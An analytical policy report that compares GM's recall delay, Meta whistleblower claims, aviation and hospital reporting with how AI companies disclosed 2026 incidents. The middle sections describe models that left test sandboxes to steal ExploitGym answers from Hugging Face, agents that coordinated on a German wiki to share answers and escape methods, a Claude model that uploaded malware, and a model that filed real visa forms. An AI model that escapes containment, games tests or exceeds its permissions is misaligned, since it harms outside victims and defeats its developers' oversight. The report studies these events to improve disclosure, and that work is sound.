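The final delay is the hardest to blame on vocabulary. By spring 2012 some GM staff knew that the switch could disable the airbags, and that September an engineer wrote in an email that "the airbags will not deploy". GM still took about 20 months to announce a recall, because managers first wanted an affordable repair, enough spare parts and an answer to every question that NHTSA or the press might ask. During the delay, in June 2013, a 23-year-old man died in Quebec when his Cobalt hit trees and the driver's airbag did not inflate.

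Valukas also found some fear. Some employees told him they took no notes at critical safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers did not want any, according to Atlanta Black Star's *General Motors Inquiry Cites Years of Negligence Regarding Fatal Defect*. Others were reluctant to raise concerns, sometimes because doing so might delay a car's development, and a few suggested they feared retaliation. His account is unusually thorough, since his investigators interviewed more than 230 witnesses. But it is not fully independent, because GM commissioned it and his law firm later represented GM in the criminal case.

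GM employees' avoidance of certain words looks more like a symptom than the main cause of the delay. Using "safety" or "stall" could lead to a recall, so an engineer who honestly thought a fault was minor had good reason to choose a milder word. AI developers will face a similar temptation wherever describing a failure in a particular way creates a legal duty to report it.

### What it cost GM

NHTSA fined GM $35 million in May 2014, the most the law allowed for a related series of violations and about two hours of the company's revenue. In 2015 GM agreed to forfeit another $900 million so that prosecutors would defer criminal charges of wire fraud and of concealing the defect from NHTSA. The recall eventually covered about 2.2 million US vehicles.

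GM had acknowledged 15 deaths by then. Automotive Fleet's *GM Resolves NHTSA Oversight* (2017) reports 124 deaths and 275 injuries linked to the switches. The larger figures match the number of claims that a compensation fund accepted without needing to prove that the switch had caused each crash.

NHTSA also tried to undo the word guidance. It required GM to disavow the offending slides in its training and to enforce a policy against retaliation. GM also had to stop delaying recall decisions on the grounds that it had not yet found the precise cause or a repair. Most of the consent order ran for three years, but these commitments have no end date.

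### Meta's researchers and their lawyers

In a more recent case, researchers say Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, discouraged them from producing evidence of harm at all. In September 2025, six current and former employees accused the company of suppressing research on harm to children, especially in virtual reality. They sent their disclosures to Congress and two federal regulators, according to *Multiple company whistleblowers expose Meta for repeatedly covering up dangers to kids* (2025), published by Whistleblower Aid, which represents them.

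The alleged restrictions came after the press published leaked internal Meta research on teenagers' mental health in 2021 and Congress began years of hearings. Meta then suggested two ways for researchers to limit the risk of sensitive work, according to *Meta suppressed children's safety research, four whistleblowers claim*. They could involve lawyers, so that attorney-client privilege would protect their communications, or write about their findings more vaguely and avoid terms such as "not compliant" and "illegal".

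The researchers say Meta suggested making their reports less specific. There is a reasonable case for advice on legal wording, since a psychologist who studies teenagers may well be wrong about whether something is illegal. But a lawyer with that concern could fairly ask her to leave out the law and describe what happened to the children, which would make the report more specific.

The advice about privilege could matter more. If a company successfully claims that a report was part of a request for legal advice, the report may never reach a regulator or a court, even if it describes the harm in the plainest words.

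The other allegations go well beyond wording. Inquirer's *Former Meta researchers* (2025) relays claims that lawyers screened, edited and sometimes vetoed sensitive research. Jason Sattizahn, one of the researchers, says his boss made him delete recordings of an interview with a teenager. He and another former researcher, Cayce Savage, also told senators that lawyers had discouraged staff from collecting evidence. If so, changing the vocabulary later would not recover the missing findings, because nobody recorded them.

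Meta denies the allegations, The Washington Post reported in *Meta suppressed research on child safety, employees say* (2025). Meta spokesperson Dani Lever said the whistleblowers had cherry-picked their examples, according to *Meta whistleblowers hearing virtual reality*. Meta also said that its lawyers never edit results. In written answers to the Senate, Sattizahn (2025) called this "a falsehood" and said that lawyers had reviewed all research in areas Meta considered sensitive, at every stage.

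Senators have seen some of the documents. A letter to Meta, published by Senator Blackburn's office, describes a "Social Issues Protocol" that requires extra review of research on topics such as suicide, eating disorders and bullying. A company might want extra review for good reasons, such as protecting the children who take part, so it is not necessarily suppression. The GM evidence is stronger because GM admitted the main facts and gave its files to investigators.

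### How aviation made it safer to report

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner flew into a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The pilots had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made almost the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but nobody had a reliable way to warn TWA's.

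The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, responded by inviting pilots to report such events. Many were reluctant because the FAA could also suspend their licences. NASA, the US space and aeronautics agency, therefore agreed to receive the reports instead. It had expertise in flying and no power to punish pilots. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976.

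A report goes through the following steps:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or member of the cabin crew describes what happened and puts their name and contact details on a detachable strip.
2. Analysts working for NASA, many of them retired pilots and controllers, read the report. They pass accidents and crimes to the responsible authorities, because the programme does not cover either.
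3. If something is unclear, an analyst phones the reporter. If the hazard is urgent, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can fix it, without naming the source.
4. NASA stamps the strip with the date and sends it back. The reporter can use it as proof of having filed a report, and NASA keeps no copy.
5. The analysts remove the names of people and companies, and they blur or delete dates, times and other details that could identify someone.
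6. They sort the report into standard categories and add it to a public database, along with the reporter's own account.

The FAA also offers limited immunity. Someone who breaks a flying rule can avoid a fine or a suspended licence by reporting it to NASA within ten days. The violation must have been inadvertent, and it must not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The person must also have had no violation on record in the previous five years. The FAA may still find that they broke the rule, but it waives the penalty. Separately, it may not use the NASA report as evidence against anyone, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime.

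These protections directly address the fear of punishment that Schauer described. NASA says it has never revealed a reporter's identity in roughly two million reports. It also warns against using the number of reports to estimate how often incidents happen, because reporting is voluntary. Immunity distorts the counts too, because a pilot who strays from his assigned altitude has more reason to file a report if he suspects the FAA noticed than if he is sure nobody saw.

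The sixth step is especially relevant to politically sensitive words because the reporter does not have to choose the official category. In a similar system, an AI evaluator could write that a model had left its sandbox and edited a log file, and an analyst in another organisation would decide whether that was a "loss of control". The analyst might still be afraid to use the term, but the factual account would be kept alongside the label.

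### Europe's duty to report

EU Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015, requires pilots, controllers, maintenance engineers and certain others in aviation to report serious hazards within 72 hours. Their employers then have another 72 hours to tell the national authority. People can also report less serious events voluntarily.

A duty to report could easily make people hide their mistakes, so the regulation combines it with what the industry calls a just culture. Under a just culture, people are not punished for honest mistakes consistent with their training and experience, but they remain accountable for gross negligence, deliberate violations and destructive acts. Employers may not penalise staff for what they report, except in cases of wilful misconduct or severe disregard of an obvious risk. Each member state must name a body to hear complaints from employees who believe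 their employer has broken this rule.

Member states are not supposed to bring proceedings over inadvertent violations that they know about only from a report, but this protection is subject to national criminal law. Pilots know that after a fatal accident, a prosecutor may take a different view of what counts as an honest mistake.

Denmark tried this combination earlier, in 2001, when it made reporting compulsory for air traffic controllers and promised them confidentiality and freedom from punishment. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. The increase reflected a change in reporting rather than an equal increase in danger. Because the duty and the protections began together, the figures don't separate their effects.

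The European Commission also published a detailed list of the events that people must report. A controller therefore only has to recognise an event on the list, and does not have to decide, as GM's engineers did, whether it was a "safety" matter. Such a list is harder to write for AI, because developers keep seeing kinds of failure that nobody would have thought to list a year earlier.

### What hospitals miss

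Hospitals provide better evidence on how much a reporting system misses, because medical records allow an independent check. The inspector general of the US health department, who audits its programmes, has done this check twice. Reviewers read the records of a sample of patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. They identified cases in which care had harmed the patient, then asked whether the hospital had noticed.

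The first report, from 2012, covered patients discharged in October 2008. Every hospital in the sample had an incident reporting system, but these systems had captured only about 14% of the harm. The inspector general's 2025 report, which covered October 2018, found that hospitals had missed half of the harm. Part of the improvement may come from a broader definition of capturing an event. Hospitals had investigated few of the events they captured, and even fewer had led to changes.

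Hospital staff often seem to have left harmful events unreported because they did not think the events belonged in the reporting system, and fear was apparently not the main reason. In 2012 hospital administrators said that staff had not seen 62% of all the harmful events as something to report. Another 25% were of a kind that staff usually reported but had missed in that instance. However, the administrators may not have known why a nurse kept quiet, and would probably not have volunteered that she was afraid of them.

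A hospital that went from capturing 14% of harm to 50% would look more than three times as dangerous in a ranking by incident counts, even if its care had stayed the same. Amy Edmondson, who later co-wrote the study of unspoken rules at work, ran into this problem in research published in 1996. She expected better-led nursing teams to make fewer drug errors. She surveyed staff in eight hospital units about their managers and teamwork, then compared the answers with the number of drug errors other researchers had detected in each unit over six months. The better-led units had more detected errors.

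Detected errors ranged from about 2 per 1,000 patient-days in one unit to about 24 in another. Edmondson suspected that nurses in the better-led units were more willing to talk about mistakes. She sent a research assistant to observe and interview the teams without telling him their error rates or survey results. He ranked the units by how openly people discussed errors, and his ranking closely matched the detected error rates. In the less open units, nurses described being blamed when something went wrong.

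Eight units is a tiny sample, and nobody knew how many errors each unit had made. Differences in patients and workload could explain some of the gap. But the hospital audits and the Danish figures support the same conclusion. A team that makes 20 errors and reports 90% of them records 18, while a frightened team that makes 40 and reports 20% records only 8. A low incident count can therefore mean that people are afraid to report, and a sudden rise may mean that they no longer are.

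### Which conditions carry over to AI

Near misses are as useful in AI as in aviation. A sandbox escape that harmed nobody can show other developers what to fix, just as hearing about United's near miss could have helped TWA. AI companies could also copy the hospital audits. AI systems keep logs, so reviewers could search a sample of them for failures and check how many of those failures staff had reported.

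Making reports anonymous is much harder in AI than in aviation. The United States has several hundred thousand pilots, and an altitude error could have happened to almost any of them. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models. If an incident could have happened at any of five companies, a stranger has a one in five chance of guessing the right one. Managers at that company may be able to identify the person who reported it if only one person ran the test.

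A useful report also contains the details that an analyst would want to delete. For *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) consulted 23 experts on how to report attacks on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with limited human involvement. A full account could include the agent's memory, tools, message history and connected systems. Much of this could identify the developer or reveal commercial secrets. Some experts also worried that attackers would target the reporting system. There is no standard for reporting such incidents yet, and Pustozerova and colleagues leave the conflict between detailed reporting and intellectual property to future research.

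One advantage of having so few companies is that they could all sign the same agreement. They might accept a system in which the recipient of a report knows which company sent it but publishes only the general lesson. That would protect trade secrets better than a public database, though outsiders would have to trust the recipient's summary.

The American version of immunity would probably do little for AI testers. It works because pilots need a licence that the FAA can promise not to take away, and AI testers don't have one. They worry about their managers and careers, and their companies worry about lawsuits, investors and government contracts. A tester is more like a GM engineer than a pilot, since she is usually reporting a fault in her employer's product, not her own mistake. The European rule against punishment by employers suits her better, although no labour law can stop a politician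 from attacking her company.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of Governor Newsom, recommends legal protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting harm after a model's release. It notes that existing regulators could act on some of these reports without new powers over AI. But no established, independent body yet exists to receive them all, as NASA does with aviation safety reports.

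CAISSI has technical expertise and, like NASA, no power to punish the people who would report to it, but it would not give an AI developer that is worried about the White House the distance that NASA gave pilots. Pilots feared the FAA, and sending reports to NASA kept their reports away from that agency. CAISSI's senior officials reportedly answer to two of the president's appointees. Complete independence from politics is evidently not essential, since NASA is also part of the executive branch and its head is a political appointee.

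## What do AI companies report about model failures, and does political pressure show?

In 2026, AI models from several companies broke into other organisations' computer systems while taking tests of their hacking skills. The companies' own documents give dates for most of these failures, so readers can separate how long a company took to notice a failure from how long it then took to tell the public. Fear of using a politically sensitive word should mainly lengthen the delay in telling the public.

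| Failure | First to disclose it | Time to notice | Time from noticing to telling the public | What the company called it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models enter Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face | 8 days | 2 days | A "security incident", later "misaligned" |
| OpenAI models take over a German wiki | Outside researchers and Reuters | 4 weeks or less | About 11 weeks | "Misalignment" |
| Claude models enter three organisations' systems | Anthropic | About 3 months for the earliest | 6 days | Closer to an "operational failure", later "misaligned" |
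| An older Claude model enters other systems | Anthropic | About 7 months | 1 to 6 weeks | "Misaligned" |
| A Claude model files US visa applications | Anthropic | About 4 months for the first | About 2 weeks | "Unintended" |

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took months to notice its failures and days or weeks to report them. Better monitoring, rather than braver staff, would have shortened most of that delay. In the wiki case, most of the delay came after the failure was noticed, so that case deserves the closest look.

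Meta and Google confirmed similar break-ins, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had already publicly disclosed their own, which made such an admission less unusual.

### A break-in that the victim announced

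Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible. They had been taking ExploitGym, a test of advanced hacking, and had left their sandbox to look for the answers in Hugging Face's database.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. An OpenAI security alert went off on 19 July, staff connected it to Hugging Face on 20 July, and the company disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack* cites Reuters' sources as saying that OpenAI did not know what had happened until after Hugging Face had contained the attack. This is consistent with OpenAI's dates, since its alert came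 three days after Hugging Face's announcement.

OpenAI had missed an earlier chance. Fortune (2026) reports that two OpenAI employees later traced the origins of the break-in to 7 May. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. When heavy agent activity crashed a software service in early July, the leaders who handled the outage did not know about the message board. They had the service repaired, and the tests resumed.

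OpenAI blames weaknesses in how it escalated warnings. An observation that might have prevented the break-in didn't reach the people who needed it, and OpenAI gives no sign that the team was afraid to speak.

OpenAI's wording became blunter as its investigation went on. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) called the break-in a "security incident" and an "unprecedented cyber incident", and described the models as "hyperfocused" on passing the test. Three days later a spokesperson said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026) that the break-in marked "an important moment for AI safety". By 26 August OpenAI was calling the models' actions "misaligned" and the episode a "warning shot", and writing of possible "loss-of-control incidents". This wording gives little sign that the company was avoiding politically sensitive words for risk.

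OpenAI was slower to release details. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasts the two companies' accounts from late July. OpenAI's full technical report followed four weeks later. An unfinished investigation is enough to explain the delay.

### Eleven weeks of silence about a wiki

From 24 May, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately used DseWiki, a German programming wiki, to share test answers and methods for escaping sandboxes. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports roughly 17,000 posts on a site that had received around 20 edits in the previous decade. A moderator noticed in June and started deleting pages. On 21 June, visitors from OpenAI's network browsed the site, and the editing stopped the next day.

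OpenAI said nothing about this in public until 5 September. By then, researchers called the Nightingale Collective had reconstructed the deleted pages, and Reuters had reported the story. According to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026), unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured the employees, but that denial doesn't cover pressure from anyone else. The employees made the most direct allegation of enforced silence in the 2026 record, but they blamed their own executives, not the government.

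OpenAI gave a different reason, saying that it had historically treated misalignment as a research question, to be written up in publications such as system cards, whereas the Hugging Face break-in was a security incident and went through the usual process for those. If so, the wording had the opposite effect to the one a chilling effect would predict, because OpenAI used the more sensitive word, "misalignment", and classifying the case that way made disclosure slower. GM's engineers had done something similar when they classed stalling engines as a matter of customer convenience, and in both companies the first classification determined who would hear about the problem.

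The explanation is plausible, because OpenAI had already described similar behaviour in research on its coding agents and in safety notes for an earlier model. But it also suits OpenAI, which offered it only after other people had exposed the episode. CTech noted that the company did not immediately say what it had known or why it had waited. External reporting was not a new idea to OpenAI, whose *Frontier Governance Framework* has a section on identifying critical safety incidents and reporting them externally. Pat Ryan, a Democratic congressman, said that after the Hugging Face break-in he and a colleague had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and that it had refused to answer.

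The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had sent it an incident report about the wiki, but would not say when the report arrived. If it arrived in June, OpenAI told a regulator promptly but kept the matter from everyone else.

According to Gizmodo, OpenAI has since conceded that it is "past time for us to define standards" for sharing such incidents. Four days after the company's admission, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had reached a dozen more websites. OpenAI had acknowledged that other sites were affected, but outside researchers counted them.

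### When the "containment fault" turned out to be misalignment

OpenAI's announcement in July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations, the earliest in April. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfigured test environment had left them connected.

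Anthropic identified the incidents by 24 July, contacted the victims on 27 July and published on 30 July. Neither of the two victims it reached had noticed anything, so Anthropic could probably have kept quiet without anyone finding out.

Anthropic described the incidents in terms favorable to its models, calling them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software around a model. This wording is close to "containment fault", the phrase the evaluator at CAISSI was tempted to write. The description was defensible, since someone had left the environment open. Anthropic also listed several ways in which its incidents differed from OpenAI's, mostly to its own advantage.

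Later in the summer, Anthropic partly revised its account. TechSpot quotes it as describing a "failure of operational security" and admitting that its models were not "perfectly aligned". On 9 September, Anthropic withdrew the July interpretation and called the models' actions "misaligned".

Anthropic had changed its view after new experiments. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded malicious software to a public library of Python code, and 15 real systems had installed it. The model kept writing that it was inside a simulation, and in July Anthropic had taken those statements at face value. Researchers then re-ran the model from various points in the transcript and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real barely changed what the model did, although unambiguous proof made it stop. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards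 carrying on.

This case suggests that relabelling that looks politically motivated may have another cause. In July, Anthropic attributed the failure to the models' surroundings rather than to the models, as an evaluator afraid of political pressure might have done. Anthropic says it had limited its analysis in order to disclose quickly. Its later conduct supports that explanation, since a company afraid of the word "misaligned" would probably not have volunteered it six weeks later. Short deadlines speed up disclosure, but companies may then report a failure before they know what kind it is.

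The September document also disclosed a fourth break-in, from January, which the first search had missed. Anthropic found it in August while collecting transcripts for an upcoming review by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

### Visa forms and a false murder tip

In late September Anthropic found some less serious cases. It had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications, one in May and 19 in August. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how an Anthropic model also sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police in July.

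Anthropic told the State Department about the visa forms on 8 October and published a report on "unintended" model actions late the next day. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) write in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that the report confirmed the police tip but gave no details about the other government agencies involved. A State Department official supplied those details. A company worried about Washington might well omit them, but it might also do so to give the agencies time to check their systems.

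The Philadelphia police complained of a delay of roughly two months. Most of that time had passed before Anthropic noticed anything.

The White House responded by demanding more disclosure. The Super Intelligence Force, a new group of senior officials, announced that "SI companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and that this was "not optional", though it specified no penalty. A company could meet this demand and also the administration's demand to call the technology SI.

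Companies may have drawn a different lesson from the tone of the response. Anthropic had come forward voluntarily, and officials said publicly that there had been "fraudulent" use of government systems. Another company that finds something similar now knows roughly what response to expect if it discloses the problem. It also knows that officials have threatened companies over late reports, so it can't assume that staying silent is safer.

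A week later, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance that called such events "super intelligence control incidents". Hoefer explains that in these incidents, an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and thereby compromises its operator's controls. The name uses Trump's preferred term and avoids "misalignment", but still places the fault with the AI system. It applies even if nobody outside the company is affected, and near misses have a separate category. The evaluator could report her sandbox escape under this name without losing much of her meaning.

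### What investors learn

Companies that sell shares in the United States must file descriptions of their material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would probably consider important. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) used these filings to see which AI risks companies disclose. They collected 9,001 incidents from public databases and 18,229 filings by 328 companies, and used a language model to sort both into the same 24 types of risk. They had filings from before and after 1,901 of the incidents.

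| | Company had warned of this type of risk | Company had not |
|---|---|---|
| Next filing mentioned it | 845 (44.5%) | 99 (5.2%) |
| Next filing did not | 7 (0.4%) | 950 (50.0%) |

In half the incidents, the company didn't mention the relevant type of risk before or after the incident. That share falls to 42% if the researchers sort risks into seven broad categories instead of 24, and to 26% if they count a warning about any AI harm.

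In a separate study, which Allmendinger and colleagues cite, Chincholikar and Chawla could identify only four of 307 incidents in filings. They looked for mentions of the particular incident, a stricter test than in the larger study, which looked for mentions of that kind of risk. The results are broadly consistent, since companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of incidents in the larger study.

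Materiality, the legal test of whether information matters to investors, explains much of what companies leave out. Filings covered the type of risk involved in 67% of incidents in which a system failed, made errors or was attacked, but only 2% of those that harmed society more broadly, such as by spreading bad information. Harm spread thinly across the public usually doesn't cost a company money the way a faulty product does, so the company can legally leave it out.

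The least-covered group overlaps with "misinformation", one of the words the Trump administration ordered NIST to remove. But this gap existed before Trump returned to office. In one of the study's examples, a November 2024 change to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. Alphabet, Google's parent company, did not warn of such a risk in its filing before the change or in the one after.

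Companies deleted old warnings after only seven of the 852 incidents for which they had given one. That is very few, even if all seven deletions happened since 2025, and companies that had grown afraid of naming certain risks would presumably have deleted more. However, the count would miss warnings that were only softened, because the researchers matched risks by type. Almost half of the valid matches relied on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole.

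The share of S&P 500 companies that named AI as a material risk in their annual reports also rose, from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025. Some of these warnings are probably boilerplate. After American regulators issued guidance on cybersecurity risks in 2011, companies started to warn of those risks regardless of how exposed they were, and the warnings became less useful for predicting which companies would suffer a breach.

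### What reviewers saw but could not print

Companies write their own incident reports and system cards. An outsider must see the originals to learn what these documents leave out, and METR has now done this several times.

In August Anthropic produced private and redacted public versions of a report on the risks from its own models. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the private version for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of a catastrophe low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful reader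 of the public version would therefore have been too reassured.

Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing. METR says it changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's checks. Anthropic therefore passed up an easy opportunity to keep criticism of its safety work away from politicians.

In November, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

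The competitive motive is believable because the redacted evidence was about research speed, which rivals would want to know. Anthropic also allowed an unwelcome conclusion to be published. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

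OpenAI's critics thought it had given its reviewers less freedom. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, examined the Hugging Face break-in. Nolan reports that OpenAI limited them to roughly the week of the breach and a few days on site. The scope excluded a separate compromise of OpenAI's own systems, which had continued after that week. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that such groups depend on the companies for access and have to weigh how hard to press them. That would be a chilling effect caused by the need for access rather than by political pressure.

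### Signs of political pressure

Most companies seem to treat "SI", the new federal name for AI, as a courtesy. *Trump, CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (Lawler, 2026) reports that none of their representatives would discuss the name on the record. Some said privately that they would use it when meeting the president and working with the government, and others did not expect it to spread beyond that. At the White House, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said "AI", corrected himself and promised to "get good at this". Several other executives kept saying "AI" in front of Trump.

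This is the kind of conformity Penney describes, but for one audience. It affects the name of the technology, but no one has shown that it affects how companies describe failures. The companies' refusal to speak on the record may be more telling, because they usually have opinions about branding.

In early 2026 the Defense Department classified Anthropic as a supply chain risk after a dispute over how the military could use its models, PBS reports. Anthropic had refused to lift its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the classification and described it as retaliation for the company's speech. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation under a different law.

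Schauer's account suggests that the California ruling would only partly reassure other companies, because they would also want to avoid a lawsuit. But Anthropic got into trouble for limiting what a customer could do, so a rival could reasonably conclude that publishing a test result is safe even though refusing the Pentagon is dangerous.

An episode in June came closer to penalising a finding about a model. Researchers at Amazon reported on what Fable 5, a new Anthropic model, could do. Their report alarmed the White House, and Anthropic disabled the model after a government security directive. The company argued that other models could do the same things, and PBS reports that many cybersecurity experts thought the government had overreacted. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) describes personality clashes behind the decision. It adds that Anthropic, the most outspoken leading developer on safety,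 had already alarmed the administration with its own model's hacking abilities. The episode did not stop Anthropic from disclosing failures, since six weeks later it publicly reported that its models had broken into three organisations.

In its October filing to go public, Anthropic warned that its stance on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*. Rahman (2026), in *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be 'Targeted' Under Trump*, quotes a more specific warning about "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel".

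Penney expects threats against particular people to chill speech the most, and a threat to someone's visa is that kind of threat. The government approved temporary skilled-worker visas for 219 people at Anthropic between 2021 and 2026. An engineer on such a visa might hesitate to put her name to an alarming report even if her employer encouraged her to.

But lawyers list even remote risks in these documents, and Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) points out that companies routinely warn investors about changes in government policy. The warning shows that Anthropic thought it could be punished for talking about safety, but it shows little about how likely Anthropic thought this was. Anthropic still discussed safety risks in the same filing, telling investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential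 risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

### Other reasons to say less

Companies toned down AI research long before anyone in Washington objected to "AI safety". Reuters reported in December 2020 that Google had introduced a "sensitive topics" review, which required researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before studying subjects such as face analysis or categorizing people by race, gender or political affiliation. A manager told researchers who had written a paper on content recommendation technology to "take great care to strike a positive tone". Google was protecting itself, which it would have had reason to do under any president.

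Motives like these should leave different gaps in the record, which makes it possible to compare them with political fear.

| Reason for saying less | Likely gap | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Political sensitivity | Milder words, especially where officials will read them | Use of "SI" with the government |
| Lawsuits | No record of what the company knew and when | Possibly the wiki |
| A share offering | Bad news held back until after the sale | None evident at Anthropic |
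| Competition | Missing details about research methods | Redactions in METR's November assessment |
| Security | Technical details delayed until someone fixes the flaw | Vulnerabilities used against Hugging Face |
| Fear of investigation | Unanswered questions about similar cases | OpenAI's reported refusal to answer Ryan |

The risk of lawsuits gives companies a strong reason to stay silent about failures but little reason to rename them. Hoefer notes that a candid report may state what failed, what engineers knew and when they knew it, which a plaintiff or prosecutor could use. Calling the failure a "containment fault" would not help much in court if the report still showed when engineers knew about it. The wiki episode fits legal caution better than political fear, because OpenAI withheld the whole event and then used the sensitive word when it first disclosed it.

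The dates count against the share offering as an explanation in Anthropic's case, though it is an obvious one to consider. Anthropic called its models misaligned on 9 September and admitted to the visa forms on 9 October, both before its filing became public on 26 October.

Security is the most easily justified reason for withholding details. If OpenAI had published the flaws its agents used before they were fixed, other attackers could have used them too. Anthropic held back most of its transcripts to protect the organisations its models had broken into. Security should no longer be a reason to withhold such details once the flaw is fixed or the victims agree to disclosure, and a company that still cites it a year later deserves less trust.

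Investigations are harder to separate from politics because politicians often start them. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, two Democratic congressmen wrote to ask about other incidents, and one promised hearings if his party won the House. Both wanted more disclosure, but a company's lawyers could still see their letters as a drawback of disclosing anything. Pressure that discourages reporting can therefore also come from people who don't object to the word "safety".

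### Disclosure after the September order

Trump's order of 29 September allows a rough before-and-after comparison. The fullest documents about the break-ins came out before it, but companies did not stop publishing afterwards. Anthropic's report on unintended actions, its filing with the phrase "existential risks" and METR's critical reviews all came out within six weeks of the order. METR's October review has "misalignment" in its title, taken from a heading in Anthropic's risk report.

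The one possible sign of softening is that Anthropic used "misaligned" in September for a model uploading malicious software, but "unintended" in October, ten days after the order, for a model filing a real form when the practice form wouldn't load. This single change of adjective is weak evidence, because the order covers neither word and the October behavior was less sinister.

It is also hard to find signs that the earlier renamings had frightened companies before the order. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in a review of the risk that AI agents might go rogue inside the companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where it says otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. In August, Anthropic admitted in its risk report that it had failed to follow its own procedures in several cases. Zvi's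 *Anthropic Risk Report* lists section headings on training a model directly on misaligned behaviour and on letting unmonitored agents use sensitive resources.

Most of this reassuring evidence comes from Anthropic, however, which has built much of its reputation on warning about AI and so would lose more than its rivals by going quiet. Its candour is a poor guide to what a developer that says less about safety would do. OpenAI's wiki incident also came to light partly by chance, because the agents had written their messages on a public website that kept its edit history. If the agents had stayed on the company's internal message board, the Nightingale Collective could not have found the messages.

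## What have government AI testers published since they were renamed?

Government testers can check what companies leave out of their own incident reports. The British and American testing bodies both lost the word "Safety" from their names in 2025 and have continued to publish. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) still releases uncomfortable findings about named American models. The US centre, now CAISI, has recently evaluated only Chinese models, and in June 2026 officials reportedly told it to pause even those evaluations.

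### The American evaluations

The US centre has published these evaluations of particular models under its successive names:

| Date | Model | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded version) | Anthropic, US |
| December 2024 | o1 | OpenAI, US |
| 30 September 2025 | Several DeepSeek models | DeepSeek, China |
| Late 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI, China |
| 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek, China |
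| 17 July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai, China |
| 23 July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI, China |
| Between mid-August and mid-October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Z.ai, China |

The first two reports covered joint tests with the British institute and included unflattering results. Publicly known jailbreaks, tricks for getting a model to break its own rules, got past most of the Claude safeguards the American testers tried.

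The switch to testing Chinese models was partly political. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the centre to examine foreign adversaries' AI when he renamed it in June 2025. That September he said its DeepSeek evaluation made clear "that American AI dominates", according to NIST, the centre's parent agency.

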